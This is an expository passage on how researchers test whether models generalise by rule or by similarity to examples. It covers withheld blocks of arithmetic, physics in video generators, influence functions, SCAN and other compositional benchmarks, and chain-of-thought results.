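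Each question contains two numbers, so all the questions for a task can be laid out on a grid. For ordinary addition the grid has 10,000 squares. Hu and colleagues withheld a 21 by 21 block of questions, 441 in all, centred on 50 + 50, and trained on the rest. They call the method leave-square-out.

The main model was GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. After training on a random 70% of the pairs, it answered all the others correctly. With the block withheld, it had over 95% of the pairs to learn from but still failed on many pairs inside the block. It was usually right near the block's edge and wrong towards the middle, which left a hole in the chart of its accuracy. The charts for GPT-2-medium, which is about three times as large, had holes too.

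The holes remained when Hu and colleagues moved the block to random places, when they repeated the scarcer numbers in the training data so that every number was equally common, and when they extended the range of numbers to 500 and enlarged the block in proportion. Accuracy did depend on the size of the block relative to the grid. GPT-2 answered every pair correctly when the block's side was 10, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. We would expect this of a model that relies on neighbours, because no pair in a small block is far from a training example. GPT-2-medium did better than GPT-2 on the larger blocks, though slightly worse on the smallest.

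Hu and colleagues also studied grokking, in which small networks suddenly learn modular addition long after memorising the training pairs. Some researchers who have examined the circuits inside such networks conclude that they run a general algorithm. Hu and colleagues trained a single-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It reached 100% accuracy with a random split, but holes still appeared when they withheld a block of side 16, about 8% of the pairs, and trained the network five times.

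That result need not contradict the work on circuits. Retraining produces a different network, and one trained on data with a hole may never have formed the algorithm that the original network runs. Leave-square-out tests what a learner picks up from a given set of data. It is weaker evidence about how a particular model, trained on data with no hole, arrives at its answers.

### Written-out steps move the holes

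Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add column by column, as people do on paper, writing out each step before the answer. Its accuracy was much higher than that of the model that answered directly on blocks of side 20 or more, but lower on the smallest block. The holes also changed shape, becoming triangles whose long sides ran along the line where a carry begins.

The model could now solve 42 + 43, for example, but not 47 + 48. Both need 4 + 4 in the tens column, and the model had seen 4 + 4 many times in the units column of other sums. But 47 + 48 also carries a 1 into the tens column, so it needs 4 + 4 + 1. The training data contained no example of that step, because nothing carries into the units column and every pair of numbers in the forties was in the withheld block. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model recites steps it has seen and cannot generalise them flexibly.

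Their description of the failure seems right, but the failure is less damning than it sounds. Column addition uses 200 basic sums, two for each pair of digits, one with a carry and one without. Withholding the block removes all examples of four of them: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. Somebody who followed the rule perfectly but looked up the basic sums in a printed table would also get stuck at 47 + 48 if the table lacked 4 + 4 + 1. Hu and colleagues' definition lets a rule-based reasoner memorise a finite stock of such facts, as long as the training set can cover them, and here it did not. The model failed to work out 4 + 4 + 1 from two facts it had seen, 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9. That is a limitation, but a model can have it and still be following the column procedure.

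### Missing rules or missing information about the symbols

A similar doubt applies to the models that answered directly. GPT-2 receives a number such as 47 as a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Nothing in the symbol shows that 47 is one more than 46, or that it is made of a 4 and a 7. The model has to learn these facts from text or from the sums.

With the block withheld, 47 still appears as the first number in 79 training pairs. Anyone who knows that the table is an addition table can work out what the symbol stands for from one entry, such as 47 + 10 = 57. But someone who has only the symbols doesn't know that, and if the symbols were truly arbitrary, the 441 missing entries could be anything. So failure on the withheld block shows that the learner's inductive bias doesn't favour addition strongly enough to fill the gap. It doesn't show whether the learner would have applied the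 rule had it known what the symbols meant.

Hu and colleagues' experiments with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, help separate the two explanations. They trained it from scratch on base-9 addition, so it had no earlier training on digits. It got 30.2% of the withheld block right, compared with 92% of new pairs under a random split. They then widened the range to 700 numbers, which gave it enough data to reach 100% under a random split, but it still failed on a large part of the block. Some of its errors look like a failure to learn base-9 notation, in which 400 follows 388. The model correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400.

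The ordinary version of Llama-2-7B, pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on the same task, had no clear hole. Its errors lay along diagonal bands that crossed both the withheld block and the training region. The hole returned when Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. This happened even though the arithmetic was identical and the model again learned its training pairs almost perfectly.

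They take this as a sign that pretraining gives a model habits suited to particular notations and no general ability to learn rules. The letters do count against a general ability. They also suggest that some of the earlier failures came from not knowing the symbols, since the same architecture filled most of the block once pretraining had made the digits familiar. (Hu and colleagues point out that pretraining may also have included some base-9 sums.)

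A stronger model does almost as well on a withheld block as on randomly withheld examples. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on base-9 addition with 18.5% of the grid withheld as one block, got 97.5% of that block right, compared with almost 100% under a random split. Hu and colleagues still see case-based reasoning in the remaining errors, and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant examples. They may be right, but this makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any success inside the block can be attributed to those distant examples. It is safer to treat the test as one-sided, since failure inside the block shows that the model needed something the missing examples contained, but success could come from either learning a rule or blending distant examples.

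Later work shrank the holes by changing the architecture rather than the data. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer, the design behind most language models, by feeding sines and cosines of its internal values into the step where it combines information from different words. This makes repeating patterns easier to represent. They fine-tuned their model and OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer of about the same size, on modular addition and on a + 2b + 3. Both learned the training pairs almost perfectly, but OLMo-1B's accuracy dropped to nearly zero in the middle of the block, while the modified model showed no obvious hole.

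Dong and colleagues infer that their model has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. It may also have started out with part of the answer, since sines and cosines capture repeating patterns, and both remainders and the last digits of ordinary sums repeat with a fixed period. Either way, the holes depend on how well a model's inductive bias fits the task, so a hole in one model is weak evidence about another with a different design. The comparison covered only two of the five tasks. Hu and colleagues' own remedy was to fine-tune models to recite explicit rules, but they aimed it at longer numbers, not at the withheld blocks.

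### Simulated balls in video

In a video, similar speeds look similar, because a slightly faster ball moves slightly further between frames. This removes most of the problem with arbitrary symbols. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated scenes that obey simple physical laws: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each model saw the first three frames of a scene, enough to work out the speeds, and had to generate the rest. The generators learned from these simulated videos alone, so the researchers knew exactly what they had seen. (Only the component that compresses the frames was pretrained.)

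A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated videos and compared them with the correct ones. For constant motion, the training speeds ran from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units. On new cases within the trained ranges of speed and size, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average velocity error of 0.012. This is close to perfect, since the measuring program alone accounts for about 0.010. Outside those ranges, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times larger. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the ranges. For a smaller model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

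These figures show that the models failed outside the range, but not how they arrived at their wrong answers. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, leaving out the speeds in between, and then tested it on the missing speeds. After the opening frames, the generated balls sped up or slowed down towards a speed from the training set. A model that had learned the law of inertia would have kept the speed constant. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds. It also improved when they restored a few speeds inside the gap while keeping the total number of videos the same.

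All the missing speeds lay inside the convex hull of the training speeds, so this was a failure of interpolation. Interpolation worked in the collision scenes, which are the closest match to leave-square-out. There, Kang and colleagues withheld square blocks of combinations of the two balls' starting speeds. If training combinations surrounded the block, the error inside it was nearly as low as in the trained region, but combinations outside the hull produced large errors. Together, these results suggest that success depends on the width of the gap and that being inside the hull is not enough.

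Withholding a block of examples did much less harm here than in arithmetic, most likely because the outcome of a collision changes smoothly with speeds visible in the model's input, so blending the surrounding cases gives nearly the right answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

### Planting misleading videos

Kang and colleagues also tried adding examples. They trained one model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls move from right to left. Then they showed both models slow balls moving right. The first model made the balls move too fast, closer to the training speeds. The second occasionally made a slow ball turn round and move left.

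The ball keeps its speed and direction in the mirrored videos, so they support the law of inertia as well as the originals do, and training on them should not have changed the predictions of a model that had learned the law. The reversals are therefore good evidence that the second model had not learned it. Kang and colleagues' explanation, that the model took a reversed video for the closest match, is less certain. Measured by velocity, a ball moving right at speed 1 is 1.5 away from the slowest right-moving training ball and 3.5 away from the slowest left-moving one, so a model that copied the closest video by that measure would never reverse the ball. Perhaps the model matches videos by how their frames look, and the frames show a slow ball's direction only faintly. Kang and colleagues don't report how often the reversals happened.

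To find out which features the models use to match a new case to old ones, the researchers tested pairs of features that pointed to different training examples. In one experiment, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. Given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square right after the opening frames, and it turned a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Every object in the training videos kept its shape, so the data fitted both "objects keep their shape" and "red things are round", and the model's inductive bias favoured the second rule.

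In similar tests of one feature against another, colour outweighed size, size outweighed speed, and speed outweighed shape. This order may depend on the values the researchers picked. They compared red with blue, and a radius of 0.7 with one of 1.4, and there is no way to tell whether those differences are equally large. Size might have outweighed colour if the colours had been more alike.

Adding the right kind of data greatly improved results on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used more complicated scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept 10 of these for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

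| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of combinations and the number of videos rose together, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects. But 0.6 million videos were already enough for the model to do well on combinations it had seen in training, and ten times as many made almost no difference on those. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos, which seems the better reading. Model size also mattered. When a smaller model was trained on all 60 combinations, 24% of its videos of new combinations were still implausible.

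The models could also combine events they had seen only separately. In one training set, each video showed either a square moving while a ball stood still, or the ball moving and bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. At test time both moved at once, and the model generated both motions correctly. So a model may imitate its examples closely and still combine pieces of several of them, rather than just copying the nearest whole video.

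### Tests of large video models in 2026

Outside researchers usually cannot remove videos from a large video model's training data, but they can train the model further on new videos. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six pretrained models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so they could calculate the pendulum length that matched the motion in each generated video.

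Li and colleagues trained the models on lamps of five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, then tested them at 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the motion of the nearest training lamp would have an error of 14 to 17%. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%. For Wan and two other models, the calculated length was always beyond the training range and on the correct side. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same videos. These had about half Wan's error on ordinary cases, but their calculated lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases.

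The models trained from scratch behaved much as Kang and colleagues' results would predict, and pretraining seems to explain why the fine-tuned model behaved differently. It is unclear what pretraining contributed. Wan's pretraining data probably included many swinging objects, so a 1.76-metre lamp lies outside the fine-tuning data but perhaps well inside the full range of its training data. The lamp test also required less extrapolation than the ball test, since the longest lamp was 17% beyond the training range and the fastest ball was 50% beyond its own.

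In another experiment, Li and colleagues put the misleading example in the input. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10. When given two seconds of a correctly timed swing to continue, five of the six models reproduced this effect, although only 1% of the training clips showed swings wider than 45 degrees. The researchers then replaced the two seconds with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width. These models still kept most of the effect, which they would have lost if they had merely continued the rhythm they had just seen.

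Models without such fine-tuning do much worse when asked for unusual conditions. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten video models scenes with a stated gravity, friction or starting speed, and used a simulator to find the value that best explained each generated video. The recovered gravity hardly followed the requested gravity, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos put through the same analysis. In one video meant to be set on the Moon, where gravity is 1.6 m/s², objects fell as if it were 11.8 m/s², closer to Earth's 9.8 m/s².

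A model that imitates everyday footage would behave like this, but so would one that ignores numbers in its instructions. The same researchers fine-tuned a model on simulated videos with varied settings, and its errors fell even for types of interaction left out of the training set. This result is encouraging, although the omitted types came from the same simulators as the rest.

*Motion Without State* (2026) kept the physical law and starting conditions fixed and changed only the visible shape of a track or the arrangement of deflectors. In nine video models, the track's shape affected an object's speed locally, but the effect did not carry forward as it would for a real object. The researchers also tried to fit a bouncing rule to each model's own videos of a single deflector, and succeeded for six models. If a model used one rule for every bounce, its fitted rule should have improved predictions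 of what happened with three deflectors. It did so for only one of the six.

Some of this work uses "out of distribution" loosely. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) showed four video models the moments before real accidents, such as a child starting to stumble, and asked for a continuation. Human judges found that between 6.8% and 14% of the continuations matched the real event. Most of the others showed routine activity carrying on. The researchers explain in a footnote that by "out-of-distribution" they mean a departure from everyday routine, and that they do not claim the models had never seen such events. Videos of people falling over are common online, so the models may have seen thousands.

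When the prompt warned that something was about to go wrong, the best model's rate of matching the real event rose from 14% to 62.2%, while the other three stayed below 20%. The best model could evidently generate accidents but had been favouring the more usual outcome. This is evidence about the frequencies in its training data, but it shows very little about whether the model can handle an event unlike anything in that data.

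*Apple-π* (2026) raises the same difficulty with combinations of physical laws. It has 400 mechanics problems and scores models from 0 to 1 on reading the labels in a picture, choosing the right formula and generating the motion. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 overall and 0.315 on motion. It scored 0.389 on problems that combine several laws, such as a ball rolling down a ramp and then flying off it, and 0.450 to 0.510 on problems with a single law. The benchmark presents the combined problems as a test of generalisation, but the model may have seen balls fly off ramps in training, and the lower score may just mean that such problems are harder.

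### When retraining costs too much

A removal test requires at least two training runs, and few people can afford to retrain a large language model even once. One cheaper substitute is to remove examples from the prompt. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 base-9 additions, each preceded by ten worked examples. Five of the examples were random, and five differed from the question in a single digit. The researchers removed every possible combination of examples from each group and measured how far accuracy fell. In all 14 questions they analysed, the similar examples contributed more. This result concerns only what the model takes from its prompt. It may not hold for familiar tasks, because they picked questions on which the examples helped a lot, in a task that the model could hardly do without them.

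A planting test is easier to run on a finished model than a removal test, because it needs only some further training. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a planting test when they mixed reworded test problems into the training of Olmo 3. Researchers can study the examples a model has already trained on by estimating the effect of removing them.

The usual tool is the influence function. It estimates how much the probability of a given answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The calculation uses two gradients, lists of numbers that give the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. One is the direction that makes the training document more probable, and the other is the direction that makes the answer more probable. If they point the same way, learning from the document also pushed the model towards the answer. In symbols, the influence of document z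 on answer q is

∇log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z),

where H describes how steeply the error on the training data as a whole rises when the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect of a document where the rest of the data hold the parameters firmly in place. For a model with billions of parameters H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of their pretraining data containing 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they mostly differed from question to question. For the mathematical problems,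 the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer, and a document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to reach a solution, for instance with a formula or code.

This suggests that the models had learned procedures from worked examples rather than retrieving stored answers, though it doesn't show that they would carry out those procedures correctly on every case. Documents could also have similar influence on similar problems because the problems share a format. And the estimate covers only small changes to the current model. If a hundred documents teach the same method, each may have little influence alone, although removing all of them would destroy the skill. Researchers can check the estimates on a smaller model by deleting the highest-ranked documents, retraining it, and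 comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number at random.

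## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

A tester can withhold combinations of colours, shapes or words, as well as blocks of sums. Unlike numbers, these have no natural order, so the withheld combinations don't form a gap in a range. Suppose a model has seen red squares, blue squares and red circles, but never a blue circle. It has had the chance to learn both the colour and the shape. A model that treats colour and shape separately should name the blue circle correctly. One that compares whole objects may not, because the blue circle shares only its colour with the blue square and only its shape with the red circle.

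### Building the test

The tester lists the parts and every combination of them, then trains the model on some combinations and tests it on the others. Every part has to appear somewhere in training. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) states this condition formally. Without it, a model's failure on blue circles, for example, might only mean that its training data contained nothing blue.

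Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, call a case "out-of-combination" if its parts are familiar and "out-of-support" if it lies beyond anything in training. The label depends on how the case is described. In their example, a cannon has fired test shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and the target needs a speed of 65. That speed is new, but it can also be described as a shot at 60 plus an increase of 5, which combines a familiar shot with a familiar change. The tester therefore has to fix the list of parts before looking at the results.

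*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses a design for two properties with the same number of values, in which each value appears in exactly k training combinations. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the model trains on 8 of the 16 combinations, and each colour appears with two shapes. The tester can raise k to add variety, or add more pictures of the same 8 combinations to increase only the amount of data.

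Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) point out in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that the training combinations must connect the parts to one another as well as include every part. Imagine a café that lists only total prices. It sells coffee and tea with milk or lemon, and juice and water with ice or mint. If coffee and tea each cost 1 more and milk and lemon each cost 1 less, every listed total stays the same, but the price of coffee with ice changes. You therefore cannot work out that price from the list, even if you know that the prices add up. You can if the list includes one more total, such as tea with ice. So when a model trained on disconnected combinations fails on new ones, we can't tell from that failure whether it can combine parts.

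### Three ways to teach a made-up category

Dasgupta and colleagues devised a test that also measures how much a learner relies on rules versus similarity. In their example, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The test object is always a green circle, so the correct answer is "dax". Separate copies of the learner train under three conditions.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Similarity learner's answer |
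|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on the feature it picked | undecided |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the examples support either answer. The learner's choice shows which feature it learns more easily. People usually favour shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect them to answer "fep".

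The zero-shot condition tests whether the learner has learned to use colour at all. Every training object is a diamond, so only colour can explain the labels, and the circle shown at test is a new shape. A similarity learner also labels the green circle correctly, because the circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep.

Partial exposure adds purple circles. The learner has now seen feps of both shapes, so a rule learner can infer that shape does not decide the label. A similarity learner now has conflicting evidence about the green circle, which matches the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape. This is the only condition that tests a new combination of parts whose roles the learner could have worked out. The researchers keep the number of examples and the balance of labels the same across conditions, so differences in the results do not come from having more data.

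They compute two measures from the accuracy on green circles:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, for one that always follows the relevant feature. The propensity is 0 for a pure rule learner. A learner that gives equal weight to colour and shape gets every answer right in the zero-shot condition and half of them right after partial exposure, so its propensity is 0.5.

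Suppose a model scores 35% under cue conflict, 92% under zero shot and 62% under partial exposure. Its feature-level bias is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so it learns shape somewhat more easily than colour. Its propensity is 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30. The model learned the colour rule well enough to apply it to a shape it had never seen, but its accuracy fell 30 points when training included some purple circles, even though the colour rule already gave the right label for those. Its generalisation therefore falls between relying on rules and relying on similarity, and is rather closer to similarity.

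A low propensity means little by itself. A second model that scored 55% under zero shot and 54% under partial exposure would have a propensity of 0.01, but only because it had barely learned the category. The two measures also affect each other. A model that learns shape much more easily than colour will lose more accuracy when purple circles appear, so a tester should report all three accuracies along with the two differences.

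### Points, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measures on learners whose methods they already knew. The data were points on a plane, with one coordinate determining the label and the other irrelevant. A linear model, which can only separate the labels with a straight line, had a propensity of zero. When they also gave it the product of the two coordinates, it used this feature and its propensity rose. Adding a penalty for using more features brought the propensity back to zero.

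Gaussian processes, which predict a point's label from the labels of nearby points, had high propensities, which rose further when the researchers shortened the distance over which points counted as near. The measure therefore gives the expected results at both extremes. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones relied more on similarity, up to a point.

In the text experiment, a small recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film", which occurs in about half of all reviews and equally often in both kinds. The network scored 19.7% under cue conflict, 84% under zero shot and 30.1% under partial exposure, so its feature-level bias was −0.30 and its propensity 0.54. It classified most reviews containing "film" correctly when the word was new to it, but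 after seeing the word in reviews of only one kind, it mostly gave that label to reviews of the other kind that contained it. A learner with no preference between the two features would have scored 50%, so part of the drop to 30.1% must come from the word being easier to learn than the sentiment.

For images, they trained networks of many sizes to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as an open mouth or blond hair. The propensity did not depend on network size, but it depended heavily on the pair of attributes and was larger when the irrelevant attribute was easier to learn. It remained above zero even when the two attributes were equally easy to learn.

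Blond men are rare in this collection of photographs, and a network trained to tell men from women often misclassified them. When the researchers withheld all the blond men from training, the network classified 60% of them correctly. When they also removed the blond women, its accuracy on blond men rose to 75%. This helped because the network could no longer learn to associate blond hair with women, whereas a rule learner would not have benefited from the change.

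Researchers who study such shortcuts often describe a dataset by one number, the correlation between the relevant and the irrelevant feature. Let a be the share of feps that are circles and b the share of daxes that are circles. With equally many of each, the correlation between being purple and being a circle is

ρ = (a − b) / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)).

In the partial-exposure condition, a = 0.5 and b = 0, so ρ = 0.5/√0.75, or about 0.58. The correlation is also 0.58 when a = 0.825 and b = 0.25, but a quarter of the daxes are then circles, so training includes green circles. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs mixed in the second set of proportions, accuracy stayed close to the zero-shot level. A model's failure under partial exposure depends on which combinations are absent, which the correlation does not measure.

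### A verb seen only on its own

The best-known test of new combinations in language is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each of which the model has to translate into a series of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time.

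When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then withheld from training every command that combined "jump" with another word. The networks still saw "jump" alone many times, and they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best of 180 network designs got only 1.2% of the withheld commands right.

On the same test with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%. The networks had seen the left-turn action in many training sequences, because the translations of commands such as "walk left" include it. They had seen the jump action only as the translation of the single word "jump". A tester therefore has to list the parts of the outputs as well as the inputs, because a word that appears only on its own in the training commands may stand for an action that appears in many of their translations.

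Even with "turn left", where the network did well, its errors followed an odd pattern. In the run examined closely, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another phrase to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". Someone who understood the parts would be unlikely to fail on those commands and succeed on longer ones.

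Lake and Baroni raised an objection to their own test. Nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so the network may have had no basis for treating the two words alike. They therefore added some commands to the training data that used "jump" in combinations. With 8 such commands, the network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner with the rule should have needed only a few examples to see that "jump" behaves like the other verbs. The steady rise suggests that the network was learning the combinations bit by bit.

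*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied directly that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Later versions avoided the isolated verb. In one, described in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), many training commands contain "around" or "right", but none contains both. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), recurrent networks did considerably better on such rearrangements, though still not systematically. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also improved on the earlier results, but their errors showed no pattern to suggest that they had learned a rule.

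Two other benchmarks are closer to ordinary language. In COGS, a model must turn sentences such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into logical formulas, and most of the 21 kinds of test involve a noun or verb that the model has seen only once. In CFQ, the model must produce the database query that would answer a question, and the designers split the data so that as few test combinations as possible appear in training. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that new combinations remained hard at every training set size, although more data kept reducing the errors.

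### Training on many small languages

By 2023, Lake and Baroni had trained a standard network to error rates below 1% on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words and word combinations, though they did not attempt new sentence structures. They used meta-learning for compositionality, the same method as in their test with made-up words and coloured discs. In ordinary training "jump" always means the same thing, but in this method each training task swaps the meanings around and gives the network a few examples from which to work out the current ones. Memorising what a word means doesn't help, so the network has to learn how to use a meaning it has just met.

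In the comparison with people, 25 participants studied 14 examples and then translated 10 new phrases. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. Both also tended to make the same mistake of translating each word into a single disc, even when the word stood for an operation. This shared mistake is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the network's training data included such errors at roughly the rate people made them.

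Goodale and Mascarenhas's objection, that the network could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times, concerns rules outside those it had practised. The SCAN result is limited in another way, because swapping the meanings of words of the same type shows the network that those words are interchangeable. Lake and Baroni had suspected in 2017 that this information was missing. The result establishes that an ordinary network can use the information once it has it, but not whether it would have discovered for itself which words belong together.

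Other researchers have found the same effect with different materials. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans*, networks trained on a range of related tasks could handle colour-animal pairings missing from the examples they had just studied. Like people, the networks did better when similar examples were grouped together rather than mixed.

### Writing out the steps

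Current language models do well on new combinations when they write out each step. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sequences of six symbols and a list of operations to apply to them. The five possible operations included reversing the sequence and duplicating symbols. For each test, they fine-tuned the model on data in which one operation appeared only by itself, while the other four also appeared in chains of three and five steps. One version learned to write the intermediate sequences, and another learned to give the answer directly. The table shows both versions' accuracy on five-step chains.

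| Operation seen only by itself | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 97.1% | 30.3% |
| Deduplicate | 93.3% | 16.9% |
| Rotate | 91.9% | 35.6% |
| Substitute | 90.7% | 21.4% |
| Duplicate | 84.8% | 17.2% |

If the test chains were drawn at random from the five operations, (4/5)⁵, or about a third of them, would not contain the isolated operation. A model that solved all of those chains and failed the rest would score about 33% without ever using that operation in a chain. The models that wrote out their steps scored far higher, and the models that answered directly scored about the same or lower.

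This test closely resembles the one with "jump", and the small model passes it. Liang and colleagues explain that written steps help because the final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong. The error on a whole chain is therefore at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that does not grow with the number of steps. Even when the chain is new, each step is of a kind the model was trained on. The model generalises the procedure of applying one operation, writing down the result and moving on. This is a real way of combining parts, but it helps only with tasks that divide into steps the model has already learned.

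Working out which parts to combine is much harder. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) showed models three pairs of small coloured grids and asked for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The models had to find the operations themselves, whereas Liang and colleagues' model received a list of them. The main model, Qwen3-8B, learned from 450 examples with a single operation and 100 with two. It wrote its programs without reasoning first.

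Ma and Anand found that many tasks that seem to require combining operations do not. Mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, so one operation can replace the two. In other cases the program needs both operations, but the examples don't show this. If every example grid is symmetrical, mirroring and then recolouring looks the same as recolouring alone. The researchers varied both properties of the 100 training examples and counted a new two-operation task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right.

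| Two-operation programs in training | Grids chosen to rule out simpler programs | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Need both operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| A simpler program does the same | 0.6% | 0.1% |

(The 18.3% leaves out one of seven training runs, which failed to converge. With that run included, the figure is 16.4%.)

Only training examples that had no simpler solution taught the model to combine operations. Test tasks must also have no simpler solution, or a model can get them right without combining anything. With 250 good examples the score rose to 33.6%, and a model four times as large reached 36.6%. The model solved up to 69% of the tasks when the last operation was one of the easier ones, but none with some other operations. Further training that rewarded correct programs did not give the ability to a model that had only seen single operations.

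### More examples or more combinations

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether scale brings systematic generalisation because they added different kinds of data. Uselis and colleagues added pictures of the same combinations and say that more data is not enough. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations and report that scaling data and model size can be enough.

Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit was about 78 percentage points lower for new combinations. Usually accuracy stayed high for one property and dropped sharply for the other, as a strong feature-level bias would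 produce.

With up to four times as many pictures, the networks' accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. This result is less informative than it sounds, because each value appeared in only one combination in that experiment. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a learner cannot tell which label refers to the colour and which to the shape, however many such pictures it sees. This is the same problem as in the cue-conflict condition.

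They have better evidence that training on a wider variety of combinations helps. When less than about 10% of the possible combinations appeared in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than guessing. When 25% to 75% appeared, accuracy was roughly 60 to 80%, and above that range it passed 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on the test itself.

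They also explain how a network could manage with far fewer combinations. Suppose its internal vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, and likewise for other objects. Then

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle,

so three familiar combinations fix the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that with vectors of this form, and provided the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get all the others right. The networks they trained came close to this form only after seeing most of the combinations, by which time they hardly needed it.

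Pretraining helps but does not remove the problem. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, two families of image models pretrained on very large collections, by training small classifiers on their internal vectors. When the classifiers saw only two combinations per value, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP was strongest on colour and the newer DINO model on shape. No model was reliable on every property, but all improved as the classifiers saw more combinations. Even in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, most noun-adjective pairings never occur.

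Redhardt and colleagues trained a simple network on artificial tasks, each made by combining a few modules from a fixed set. The network received an input and a description of the task. As they increased the number of different training tasks, the network began to solve tasks it had never seen, and larger networks did better. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. In one set-up with 16 modules combined three at a time, its predictions on unseen tasks were almost perfect.

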